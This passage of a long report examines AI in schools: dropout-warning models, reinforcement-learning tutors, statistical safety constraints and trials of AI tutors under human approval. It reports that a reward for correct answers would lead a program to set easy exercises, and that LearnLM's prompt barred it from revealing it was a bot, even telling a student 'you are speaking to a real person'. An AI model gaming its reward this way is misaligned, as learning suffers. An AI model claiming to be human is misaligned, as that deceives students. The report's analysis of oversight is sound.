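Another school has the same number of students at risk and a much worse model. Its list also has ten names, but only five of those students are at risk. This school gives everyone on the list a tutor, and tutoring keeps two of those five in school, so eight students leave instead of ten.

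The number of extra graduates is the sum of the changes that help makes for each student who gets it:

$$\text{extra graduates} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{helped}} \left(p_i^{\text{with help}} - p_i^{\text{without help}}\right)$$

A dropout model estimates only the last term, a student's chance of graduating without help. The students with the lowest chance may not be the ones the school can help most. The type of help also matters. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction gave the example of a high-risk student with low attendance, whose school could respond with a programme to improve it. Ruth, the student from the first section, missed school in January because she was looking after her mother. A programme of reminders and rewards wouldn't change that, but a counsellor who found out the reason might be able to arrange some care at home.

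Wisconsin's education department offered schools training and an action guide for the dropout warnings. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically collect data on what they did. If the warnings had no effect, the state couldn't tell whether counsellors had ignored them or had tried things that didn't work.

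Schools can do better when warnings come with a procedure for helping students. In a one-year trial with 73 schools, about half adopted a different early warning system, EWIMS, which also guides staff in choosing and monitoring help. The State of Michigan's *Michigan EWIMS Implementation Guide* reports that EWIMS reduced chronic absence and course failures but had no significant effect on low grade averages, suspensions or students falling behind on credits. The trial was too short to measure graduation.

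### Sending help to schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They built two models and tested them on about 40,000 students. One used everything in the record. The other used only facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, spending per student and local incomes, so it gave the same score to everyone at the same school. They then took the 11% of students with the lowest scores from each model, roughly the share that DEWS labelled red. Of the students the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model picked.

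Suppose the state has a programme that raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Each group has about 4,400 students, so the programme would produce about 220 extra graduates whichever group received it. The full model's greater accuracy adds no graduates here, because students in both groups have plenty of room to improve. School-level data also costs less to collect, and the state can use it to target measures that can't be given to students individually, such as smaller classes. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

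The argument depends on the programme helping both groups equally. Suppose instead that it helps one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so. The full model's group has about 1,716 such students and the school-level group about 1,408, so the programme would produce about 215 extra graduates in the first group and 176 in the second. Perdomo and colleagues see no reason to expect a much larger effect in the higher-risk group. They point out that the school-level group has better attendance and test scores, so its students may be closer to graduating and easier to help. Nobody has tested this with an actual programme.

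School-level targeting also misses struggling students at successful schools. According to the full model, about 10% of the students in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating but fell outside the school-level group. The researchers expect staff at those schools to have more time for them. That may be true on average, but some of these students could still go unnoticed. The researchers also warn that their results depend on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not apply to a place like New York City.

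Ofqual's formula also used a school's past results, and it harmed strong students at schools with weak records. The same kind of information is much less dangerous when a state uses it to decide who gets help, because a mistake may give a tutor to a student who would have graduated anyway, but it doesn't lower her grade.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts it wanted to explore tools to meet the current needs of staff and students.

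### What differed besides autonomy

The New York model, which made placement decisions, had clear benefits, but the benefits of the Wisconsin model, which only advised, were uncertain. This difference should not be attributed to autonomy alone. A placement directly changes which course a student takes, and the New York colleges already had those courses and could move teachers from remedial to college-level classes. In Wisconsin, a red label alerted a counsellor to another student but did not give the counsellor more time to help.

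The two models were also used for different purposes. A college has to put every new student in some course, so it only has to choose which rule to use, whereas a school doesn't have to act on a dropout warning, and what would help may be beyond its control. Graduation was also harder to change than passing a course, because it takes four years rather than one term. Finally, the New York researchers compared a model with a test, while those in Wisconsin compared two labels from the same model.

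With more autonomy, the Wisconsin model could have enrolled every student with a red label in tutoring. Every red label would then have led to action, but this would have helped only if the tutoring was good, and about 70% of the places would have gone to students who were going to graduate anyway.

To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to keep the model and the courses the same and vary only who decides. A college could let the model place a random third of its new students directly, show its recommendation to a counsellor for another third, and have counsellors place the rest without seeing it. If students placed by counsellors who saw the recommendation did better than those placed by the model alone, the counsellors' judgement would be worth paying for. If they did worse, the college could check the cases where counsellors overruled the model to see whether those students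 had told them something that wasn't in the record.

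## Mathematical limits on automated teaching decisions

The New York colleges' model made one decision about each student in each subject. A tutoring program like Ruth's makes hundreds, and each exercise changes what she is ready for next. Such a program can learn its own teaching policy by reinforcement learning. The designers decide what earns points, and the program adjusts its choices to collect as many as possible. The result is an AI agent in a narrow sense. It pursues a goal over many steps, but it can only choose the next piece of teaching.

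Nobody can approve every exercise, so before a school adopts a new policy, some researchers require strong statistical evidence that it does no harm. Prompts and message approval, by contrast, limit a chat tutor during the lesson. The statistical evidence has to come from many students, which is a problem for small groups with unusual needs.

### How a program learns what to teach next

The designers have to define a state, an action and a reward. In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026), the state is the learner's condition before the next step, the action is the piece of knowledge that the program recommends, and the reward is the learning gain that follows. The program looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

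$$\max_{\pi}\; E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after action $t$, and $T$ is the number of actions. Because the sum covers the whole course, the program can give up points now for more points later. A hard exercise that Ruth gets wrong today may be worth setting if it helps her with the next ten.

The program can observe only Ruth's answers, not what she knows, and she may guess correctly. Designers are therefore tempted to reward something easy to count. Suppose the program gets one point for each correct answer. In ten minutes Ruth can do ten easy exercises, with a 95% chance of getting each one right, or four hard ones, with a 60% chance. The easy exercises earn 9.5 points on average and the hard ones 2.4. The program will learn to set easy exercises, even if the hard ones would help her remember more a month later.

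A 2026 experiment produced a mild version of this. The reward was one point for each correct quiz answer and 500 points for reaching mastery, minus one point for each step. The learned policy cut the steps to mastery from about 37 to about 25, and it chose quizzes 36% to 39% of the time, at the expense of teaching and review. An equal three-way split would have been 33%, so the tilt was small, and quizzes can also help people remember. A more serious problem is that the experiment didn't model forgetting. Scheduling review therefore had little benefit, and the 25 steps don't measure what a student would still know a month later.

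### What happened in trials with students

A review of the research up to December 2018 found 41 studies that compared a learned policy with some other way of choosing what to teach. In 21 of them, the learned policy beat every alternative. In four it helped only the weaker students, in four it beat some alternatives but not all, and in ten there was no significant difference. An alternative won in one. (These published counts add up to 40.)

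Success depended heavily on the task. Learned policies did better in 11 of 14 studies that taught vocabulary or other separate facts. No study found that the learned policy beat all the alternatives when the program had to order topics that build on one another, as in Ruth's maths course.

The reviewers concluded that reinforcement learning had worked best when researchers constrained it with ideas from psychology and the learning sciences. Psychologists have good models of how people forget words, and a program can use them to decide when to repeat a word. An early model that ignored forgetting gave no significant benefit. In one study, a policy based on a psychological model not fitted to student data beat a policy learned from data. However, the tasks with the best theories also tend to be the simplest, which may explain some of the success.

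The count of 21 successes also makes the method look better than it is, because most of the studies that found a benefit compared the learned policy with a random order or another weak alternative. Of 15 studies in classrooms, only three found that the learned policy was significantly better overall, and another four found a benefit for weaker students.

### Newer rewards and their side effects

Several 2026 papers try to build better teaching into the reward. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* draws on the theory that people learn best from material just beyond what they know. *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, which concerns when to give students access to generative AI, defines the reward as the sum of five terms. One rewards finishing the task, one subtracts a little for each unit of time, and three come from theories of learning. One of these theories, productive failure,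 holds that students can benefit from struggling with a problem before they get help.

The time penalty discourages the program from letting students struggle, while the productive failure term rewards it, so the result depends on their weights. If the penalty subtracts 0.1 points every five seconds, three minutes of struggle subtracts 3.6 points, and the program will learn to allow it only if the other terms make up for that loss. If a designer sets the penalty slightly too high, the program will give help early even though its reward includes a term for productive failure.

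*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses a simpler reward. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns more the harder the exercise. With $x$ for the student's proficiency, $a$ for the difficulty and $a_{\min}$ for the lowest difficulty available, the expected reward is

$$\bar{r}(x,a) = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-a)}}$$

The fraction is the chance of a correct answer. This reward removes the incentive to set easy exercises, but it has a side effect. For example, on an invented proficiency scale from 0 to 4, the weaker student is at 1 and the stronger student is at 4.

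| Difficulty | Weaker student's chance | Expected reward | Stronger student's chance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 27% | **0.54** | 88% | 1.76 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.36 | 73% | **2.19** |
| 4 | 5% | 0.19 | 50% | 2.00 |

The program would give the stronger student exercises that she solves about three times in four, and the weaker student exercises that she fails about three times in four. If the scale started five levels lower, the weaker student would get exercises that she usually solves, so a seemingly technical choice about where the scale begins could determine whether she gives up. The paper describes its reward as a way to place students at the edge of what they can do, not as a direct measure of learning.

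### A condition that benefits can't outweigh

The obvious way to prevent such side effects is to subtract points when something bad happens. But then a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh the harm, and someone has to guess how many points to subtract. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), proposed a separate condition instead. The designers look for a learning algorithm $a$ that solves

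$$\max_{a}\; f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, and $a(D)$ is the policy or model that the algorithm produces from it. The expected benefit is $f$. The harm measure $g$ is above zero when the harm is unacceptable, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance of producing a harmful result. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and a school learned a policy from each of many separate data sets, at most about 5% of those policies would be harmful. The 5% refers to whole policies, so it doesn't mean that one student in 20 comes to harm.

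The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. In one of their algorithms, Thomas and colleagues put 20% in the first part and 80% in the second.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate that promises a large benefit and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate how harmful the candidate could be after allowing for chance.
4. Adopt the candidate if that upper bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the school keeps its existing teaching.

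The second part of the data must play no role in choosing the candidate. If a program picks the best of several hundred policies, that policy may look harmless partly because it happens to suit the students whose data was used to pick it. For the same reason, a company whose candidate fails can't keep testing new ones on the same students until one passes. Out of 20 harmful candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, one would pass on average.

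Thomas and colleagues tested the reinforcement learning version of the approach on simulated patients with diabetes. A standard program often proposed insulin policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The program with the condition never did so in 200 trials. This is good evidence that a penalty and a condition can have different effects, though a simulated patient is much easier to predict than a teenager in a maths lesson.

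### Predicting university grades

The experiment on student data used prediction models, which are not AI agents. Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, over their first three semesters at university. A university could use such predictions to filter applications, as the University of Massachusetts notes in its account of the research. The predictions would then inform a high-stakes decision.

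The researchers measured harm by comparing the average error for women with the average error for men:

$$g = \big|\,E[\hat{Y} - Y \mid \text{women}] - E[\hat{Y} - Y \mid \text{men}]\,\big| - 0.05$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted grade and $Y$ is the actual grade. Under this measure, a model may predict higher grades for one sex if that sex does get higher grades. If it overestimates one sex's grades and underestimates the other's, the two errors must not add up to more than 0.05.

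Three standard methods all failed, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 against women. A gap that size arises if a model predicts women's grades 0.14 too low and men's 0.14 too high. When the researchers added the condition, with $\delta$ at 0.05, the gap fell to 0.03 or less. The condition also made the predictions slightly less accurate overall.

They also tried a plain penalty for unequal errors. With a weight of 0.1 the gap was still 0.26, and with a weight of 1 it was 0.04. So a penalty can work, but the person who sets it can't easily tell in advance which weight is right. The limit of 0.05 is easier to discuss with an admissions office because it is in grade points.

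In a second experiment, the researchers predicted whether students would average at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Two existing methods for fair prediction each violated at least one definition, often when they had little data. The algorithms with the condition stayed within the 5% limit every time, but with little data they often returned no solution.

### Applying the condition to a tutoring system

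Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, applied a condition of this kind to teaching. Their algorithm, RobinHood, deals with a simpler problem than a whole course, in which the system makes one choice for each student, based on her record, and gets one reward. The system doesn't act over several steps, so it falls short of an AI agent. They used a user study with a tutoring system to test RobinHood under several definitions of fairness. They also proved that the chance of it returning an unfair policy is no higher than a limit the user sets.

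RobinHood learns from records of past choices, so a school can assess a new policy before using it with students. A standard method is to reweight the records. Suppose a tutor has randomly shown half its students a video and the other half a worked example, and a new policy would show the worked example to 90%. Each student who saw the worked example gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each who saw the video gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average of their results estimates how students would have done under the new policy.

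This works poorly for teaching methods that the old system rarely used. If only 5% of students had seen the worked example, each of them would count 18 times, and a few unusual students could decide the result.

A policy that maximises reward alone can create or widen gaps between groups, which is a reason to want such conditions (*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, 2025). The paper also criticises RobinHood's policy search as hard to apply to large, detailed datasets, which is a problem because the safety test needs a lot of data.

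### Why 500 students pass and 100 fail

Suppose a group of schools has long records showing that students average 60% on a fractions test taken a month after the unit. The schools try out a candidate policy on students whose data were not used to choose it. Each student's harm is 0.60 minus her score, so it lies between −0.40 and 0.60, an interval of width 1. The students average 68%, so the mean harm is −0.08.

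Hoeffding's inequality turns that mean into an upper bound:

$$U = \bar{Z} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\bar{Z}$ is the mean harm in the sample, $b$ is the width of the interval and $n$ is the number of students. If $\delta$ is 0.05, then before the schools collect the results, there is at least a 95% chance that the bound they calculate will be above the true mean harm. This holds for any pattern of scores, as long as the students' results are independent.

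With 500 students, the bound is −0.08 + √(ln 20 / 1,000), or about −0.025. This is below zero, so the policy passes. With 100 students, it is −0.08 + √(ln 20 / 200), or about +0.042, and the policy fails.

Now suppose the 500 are students who grew up speaking English and the 100 are recent arrivals who are still learning it. Both groups gained eight percentage points. The first group gets the new policy and the second keeps the default, although nothing suggests that the policy harms the students learning English. With a gain of this size, a group needs at least 235 students to get the new policy. If the gain were half as large, it would need 937.

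When a policy fails the test, students keep the existing teaching, so they are safe only if that teaching is acceptable. Thomas and colleagues say the method suits cases where returning no solution doesn't itself cause harm. Schools have often designed their default teaching for the majority, so it may suit the recent arrivals worst. The test protects these students from bad policies, but it can also block a policy that would teach them better.

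Schools can test a policy with fewer students if they accept a weaker guarantee, such as the one from Student's t-test. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide bound because it allows for any pattern of scores, including one where every student gets either 0% or 100%. The t-test uses the actual spread. If the 100 students' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the upper bound is −0.08 + 1.66 × 0.02, or about −0.047, and the policy passes. With the same mean and standard deviation, 20 students would be just enough.

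Thomas and colleagues found a similar difference in a simulated hiring example. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the version with the t-test needed about 10,000. But the t-test's guarantee is only approximate, because it assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve. That assumption is least reliable in small groups where a few students do extremely badly, which are the groups the schools most need to protect.

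The schools could also pool results from recent arrivals across a region. That helps if a 12-year-old from Ukraine and a 15-year-old from Somalia respond to the policy in similar ways. If they don't, the result is a precise average that describes neither of them. A teacher can instead try the new exercises with one student, watch how he gets on for a week, and stop if they don't help. She has no statistical guarantee, but the decision is reversible and risks only a week of one student's maths.

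### Who chooses the measure of harm

Thomas and colleagues let the user of the algorithm define $g$, the measure of harm. In a school system, that user would probably be an official or a software company, not a student. The algorithm then enforces whatever definition they chose. If they count a low share of correct answers during the lesson as harm, a policy that sets easy exercises will meet the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that the user never thought of.

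Reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a policy raises fluent English speakers' scores by eight points and recent arrivals' by three. The policy passes a rule that no group may do worse than before, if there is enough data. It fails a rule that the gap between the groups may not grow by more than two points, and both groups lose their gains. The first rule is better if the aim is for everyone to learn fractions, while the second makes sense if the students later compete for the same places in advanced maths.

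Some requirements cannot be met together. In the hiring example, the two groups really did differ on average in what the model was predicting, so no model of the kind used could give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors. An algorithm required to meet both conditions will return no solution, which at least forces someone to choose between them.

Protecting more groups makes the test harder for each one. In the framework, each condition has its own chance of failure. With ten groups and a 5% limit for each, the chance that the policy harms at least one group could be as high as 50%. To cap the overall chance at 5%, the school can set each limit at 0.5%, but then each group needs 414 students instead of 235 to confirm the same eight-point gain.

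### When students change

The guarantee applies only to students like those in the data. If next year's students have missed more school, or start getting homework answers from a chatbot, the guarantee no longer applies to them.

The review of the 41 studies describes a trial in which a policy for teaching fractions did worse than simulations had predicted. The researchers had simulated the policy under several models of how students learn, and several of those models predicted that it would beat the existing order of topics. In the trial it made no significant difference. The researchers later found that the students differed from those in the earlier data and that the program had presented problems in a different order. Their simulations offered no formal guarantee, but a guarantee calculated from the same data would not have accounted for these differences either.

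Schools can test again each year with new students, but they need to allow for the repeated tests, because each one gives a harmful policy another chance to pass. If all ten candidates over ten years were harmful and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. Schools should also keep some students on the old policy, if they can do so fairly, because otherwise they can't tell whether a fall in scores comes from the new policy or from the students.

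### An average gain can hide losses

Suppose the new fractions policy raises the scores of 400 students by 15 percentage points and lowers the scores of the other 100 by 20. The average gain is eight points, so the policy passes as before. Those 100 students may have nothing in common that the school records, in which case separate tests for each group wouldn't reveal the problem. The school also couldn't identify them from their scores, because it can't know how each student would have done under the old teaching.

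A different $g$ can give some protection. The schools could require that no more than 10% of students score below 40% on the later test. Each student counts as 1 if she scores below 40% and 0 otherwise, and the same formula applies. With 500 students, the policy passes only if 22 or fewer score below 40%, although 10% would be 50 students. A policy that left many students far behind would now fail, however much it helped the others.

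It still wouldn't help a student who drops from 90% to 70%, because she remains well above the line. It also wouldn't help any of the 22 who fell below the line under a policy that passed. But the schools have those students' names, and a teacher could go through the test with each of them and change what the program sets next.

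## Trials of AI tutors under different limits

A single message from a chat tutor has low stakes, like a single exercise, but the effects add up. If the tutor tends to give Ruth the answers, her homework will be correct, but she will have little idea how to do the maths when she sits the placement test in June.

A school can limit an AI tutor by writing rules into its prompt, having a person approve each message, or having a teacher walk around the room while students chat. Researchers have tried all three in classrooms. The tutors in these trials could only write messages, so they were chatbots rather than AI agents. The trials give fairly good evidence that the prompt matters, but much weaker evidence about what the human supervisors added.

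### An ordinary chatbot and a restricted one in Turkey

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey different kinds of help with practice problems. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, a restricted version prompted with teachers' advice on common mistakes and instructions to give hints without the answer (Edutopia). A third group had only traditional resources such as the textbook (Knowledge at Wharton). The students then took an exam without AI.

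During practice sessions, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group that had practiced without AI. The restrictions in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm.

These changes are relative, so if the group without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 in practice and 60 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 59 in practice and 50 in the exam. The GPT Tutor group would have averaged about 91 in practice and near 60 in the exam. A school that judged the chatbots by practice scores would have been happy with either, even though the GPT Base group did worse in the exam than the group without AI. A program that learned its teaching policy from practice scores would have made the same mistake.

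Bastani and colleagues found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Many simply asked it for the answer. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students also copied its wrong answers and misjudged how much they had learned. So a school can't rely on students to notice when a tutor is doing their work for them. A current model would make fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4, but students who copy correct answers don't learn much either.

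GPT Tutor had two things that GPT Base lacked, the teachers' advice and an instruction to withhold answers, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a prompt can be enough to change exam results. But the limit covered only the practice sessions, and students could still use ordinary ChatGPT on their phones for homework.

It may also matter who decides when help arrives. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Craig Barton, who helped build the maths platform, describes a study of chess practice from the same research group. Learners who could ask for hints whenever they liked did worse than learners who got tips at regular intervals. Those who could ask knew that doing so was bad for their learning, but they kept asking.

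### Five UK schools where tutors approved every message

Hundreds of UK secondary schools use Eedi in maths lessons. Its designers have linked each wrong answer in its multiple-choice questions to a particular misconception. In 2025 the company and Google tested LearnLM, a language model that Google had adapted for teaching, and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025).

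The trial lasted seven weeks and included 165 students aged 13 to 15. Eedi randomly assigned 91 of them to get a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and the other 74 to get a live chat. For each chat, the platform then chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human tutor supervising. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. A supervised chat worked like this:

1. The platform sent LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.
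2. LearnLM drafted a message.
3. The tutor approved it, edited it or wrote a new one.
4. The student saw the result and replied, and LearnLM drafted the next message.
5. After the chat, the student tried the same question again.

This is prior approval, and the tutors had to revise each draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves.

The prompt also required LearnLM to ask one question at a time, keep messages short and never give the answer. It barred the model from revealing that it was a bot, and one of the sample replies to a rude student included "you are speaking to a real person". That claim was partly true, because a human tutor checked every message and Eedi had told students that their tutors might use AI. It would be false if Eedi kept the prompt but removed the tutor.

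### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors sent 74.4% of them unedited and changed or replaced the other 926. The report's headline figure of 76.4% also includes messages in which the tutors edited only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or change an emoji.

| Main reason for the edit | Share of edits | Share of all drafts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | 11% | The student had the right answer and the draft asked her to explain it; the tutor gave the explanation instead |
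| Clarity | 33.6% | 9% | The draft asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context"; the tutor asked how many students were in the class |
| Tone | 19.5% | 5% | The tutor changed "Okay" to "Great" |

In their main discussion, Google and Eedi name pacing and tone as the two primary reasons, although clarity accounted for more edits than tone.

The pacing edits mostly let students move on. LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had found the answer, and all five tutors interviewed said that this frustrated students. This happened partly because the prompt allowed LearnLM, once a student had the right answer, either to send her back to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case she had guessed. A stricter instruction, such as a maximum of one follow-up question, might have prevented many of these edits. But some students who answer correctly have guessed, and an experienced tutor can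 often tell from how they reply.

An approval rate for single messages can also be misleading about whole conversations. A typical supervised chat had about eight turns. If LearnLM drafted eight messages and each had a 74.4% chance of approval without edits, only 0.744⁸, or about 9%, of chats would have reached the student unedited. With four drafts per chat, about 31% would have. Tutors probably made several edits in some chats and none in others, so the true share of unedited chats may be higher. Even so, tutors must have partly rewritten the conversations of many students "tutored by LearnLM".

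### Five errors, at least

After the trial, tutors reviewed the drafts they had changed. They found nothing harmful but did find five factual errors. In one, LearnLM wrote that the student had chosen "Certain" when she had chosen "Impossible". In another, it got the highest common factor of 6 and 9 wrong.

Google and Eedi put the error rate at 0.1%, or five of 3,617 drafts. The review covered only the drafts that tutors edited, so this figure assumes that the 2,691 approved drafts contained no errors. If a tutor overlooked a mistake, the draft counted as approved and nobody checked it again. Another five errors would have reached students if tutors noticed half of all errors, and another 20 if they noticed one in five.

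Someone who hadn't worked on the trial could check a random sample of the approved messages. If 300 of them contained no errors, the error rate among all approved messages would probably be below 1%, which could still mean up to 27 errors.

The approval rate may also partly reflect tutors deferring to the drafts. A tutor with several students waiting has a reason to accept a draft that is merely good enough. In a simulation after the trial, with other tutors playing the students, tutors at full capacity handled 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM's drafts and 2.3 without them. The researchers estimated that a tutor with the drafts could complete about 41 chats an hour. At eight drafts per chat, that leaves about 11 seconds per draft, which is probably enough time to spot a wrong number in a one-line message but not to think of a better question.

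The tutors changed a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, so they weren't approving them automatically. But the trial can't show how many of the approved replies they would have written differently without a draft. Eedi could find out by asking tutors to answer a random sample of student messages before they see LearnLM's drafts.

### The advantage on new topics

Google and Eedi measured whether students could correct their mistake, whether they got any later question in the unit right, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right.

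| Correct answer on | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question after the help, same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the written hints at correcting mistakes. The last result is the most interesting because the next unit covers a new topic. Students did 5.5 percentage points better on it after a supervised LearnLM chat than after a chat with a human tutor alone. Under the researchers' assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true difference is between −1.4 and +12.4 points, and a 93.6% chance that supervised LearnLM was better. That is promising but not conclusive, yet Eedi announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support.

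The comparison also left out chats after which the student didn't start another unit in the sequence that day. It included 75% of the human tutors' chats and 70% of the supervised LearnLM chats. That gap may be due to chance, but supervised chats took longer in the simulation, and if weaker students more often ran out of time after them, the result would overstate how well LearnLM did.

Barton reports a possible explanation from Bibi Groot, who led the research for Eedi. The prompt made LearnLM ask students how they had reached their answer, while the human tutors tended to identify the misconception and fix it quickly. If she is right, human tutors told to ask the same questions might do just as well. Some tutors picked up the habit during the trial. One said LearnLM's drafts had led her to ask students what made them think of their answer, instead of trying to work out the misconception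 herself. Tutors who did this in their own chats would have made the difference between the groups look smaller.

### What approval contributed

No group in the trial used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial didn't test how reliable it is unsupervised. Stanford SCALE, a Stanford University initiative that reviews research on AI in schools, nonetheless says in its *Research Notes* that the results suggest AI can be reliable "on its own".

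It isn't clear whether approval helped students learn. Tutors may have kept students from giving up by cutting LearnLM's questions short. But if Groot is right that those questions are why students did better on the next topic, the tutors may also have removed some that would have helped.

Stanford SCALE also describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offered tutors three suggested replies to choose from, edit or regenerate. The AI advised tutors rather than acting with their prior approval, and having to choose may make it harder for tutors to accept a suggestion without reading it. Among the 1,000 elementary school students in the trial, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to nine points for students whose tutors were less experienced or had lower ratings. Again, no group of students used the AI without a tutor.

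To measure what approval contributes, researchers would have to send some of LearnLM's messages without it. They would need many more chats than in 2025, when the comparison on new topics used 704. If approval changes the success rate by $d$ percentage points, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change is roughly

$$n \approx 704\left(\frac{2.8 \times 3.5}{d}\right)^2$$

where 3.5 is the standard error of the 2025 estimate in percentage points and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for this chance of detection. For a change of three points, that is about 7,500 chats.

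Companies have a strong financial reason to want the answer. Using the simulation, Google and Eedi estimated that a chat costs £0.997 with a human tutor alone and £0.861 with supervised LearnLM, of which the AI accounts for £0.0037. So supervised LearnLM saves about 14%, while unsupervised LearnLM would save more than 99%, before the costs of running the service.

Eedi already plans to reduce approval. According to Barton, it wants to let the AI run independently and alert a human moderator when a conversation goes off track, which is a form of monitoring. A moderator could then catch harmful or false messages. But in 2025, tutors changed 926 drafts and found factual errors in only five. A system that looked only for errors and harmful content would not have flagged the others, including about 400 in which LearnLM had misjudged the pace.

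### The 2026 follow-up: how much should the AI know about a student?

Eedi and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, began a larger trial in April 2026. Eedi's *Launched* reports 1,525 students in ten UK schools. The AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) lists a planned 1,200.

| Group | Planned size | Help after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
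| Standard content | 225 | Fixed explanations and practice |
| AI with lesson information | 375 | Chat based on the question, the answer and the misconception |
| AI with lesson and student information | 375 | The same, plus the student's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum |
| Human tutor | 225 | Chat with a tutor who has no AI |

A tutor reviews every message in both AI groups. Eedi expected results by September 2026 but has apparently not published them yet.

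The design fixes some weaknesses of the first trial. Each student stays in one group for the whole period, so the effects can build up. The main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company, instead of the next question on Eedi. But the trial still has no group that uses the AI without approval, so it can't measure the effect of approval.

A trial can show whether giving an AI tutor information about the student helps. In 2025, one human tutor liked to greet students she had already helped, but LearnLM couldn't do this because its prompt contained nothing about earlier chats. A student's history could also help with pacing. If a student has answered five similar questions correctly this month, the AI has less reason to suspect that another correct answer is a lucky guess.

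On the other hand, a tutor that knows about a student's past failures may expect too little of her. The 2025 prompt already contained some personal information, including a predicted quiz score. For students predicted to score below 50%, LearnLM was instructed to use "brief, simple language". If the prediction was too low, the student got easier conversations and fewer chances to show that it was wrong. The instructions could also conflict. For a Year 10 student with a low prediction, the prompt would have included one instruction to use nuanced language and complex topics and another to use simple language.

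Barton describes a Stanford study of an AI tool that gave feedback on writing. When the tool had students' gender and ethnicity, it gave Black students more praise and softer criticism than White students. Barton writes that this is why Eedi's tutor gets information about what students know but not their name, age, gender or ethnicity. But in 2025 the tutor's prompt included the student's first name and year group, and a first name often suggests gender and sometimes ethnicity.

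If the trial found no difference between the two AI groups, the result would be hard to interpret. Tutors may correct drafts that are worse because the AI lacked information, so that students in both groups end up reading similar messages. Eedi could check this by comparing how often tutors edited the drafts in each group. The extra information may also have an effect too small to detect. According to the registration, the trial has a 99.2% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but only a 58.6% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, which would move an average student from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

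A single term may also be too short to show an effect. Barton reports that an earlier two-year trial of the whole Eedi platform, with 3,448 students, showed no clear benefit after six months but an effect of 0.17 standard deviations after a year.

Eedi has planned a trial for the 2026–27 school year with students from low-income families. In the trial, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *Bridging the Gap*, the AI starts a chat after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the student asks for one. The public description doesn't make clear whether a person approves the AI's messages. If nobody does, much would depend on students recognising when they need a human tutor, and the Turkish students were poor judges of their own learning.

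### Sierra Leone: a teacher in the room, but no approval

Google has also tested an AI tutor that students used directly. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Fab AI, an education organisation, led the evaluation. The researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes in each school and grade, as far as numbers allowed, to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classes had their usual lessons.

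The students used Guided Learning, a Gemini setting meant to lead them through a problem with questions. Google locked their accounts to this setting, so they couldn't switch to the ordinary chatbot.

Teachers supervised the lessons but didn't approve messages. They set the aims, wrote the first prompts for students to type in, and paired students at a shared device. While the pairs worked, they walked around to keep students on task and help those who were stuck. Each class then discussed what it had learned.

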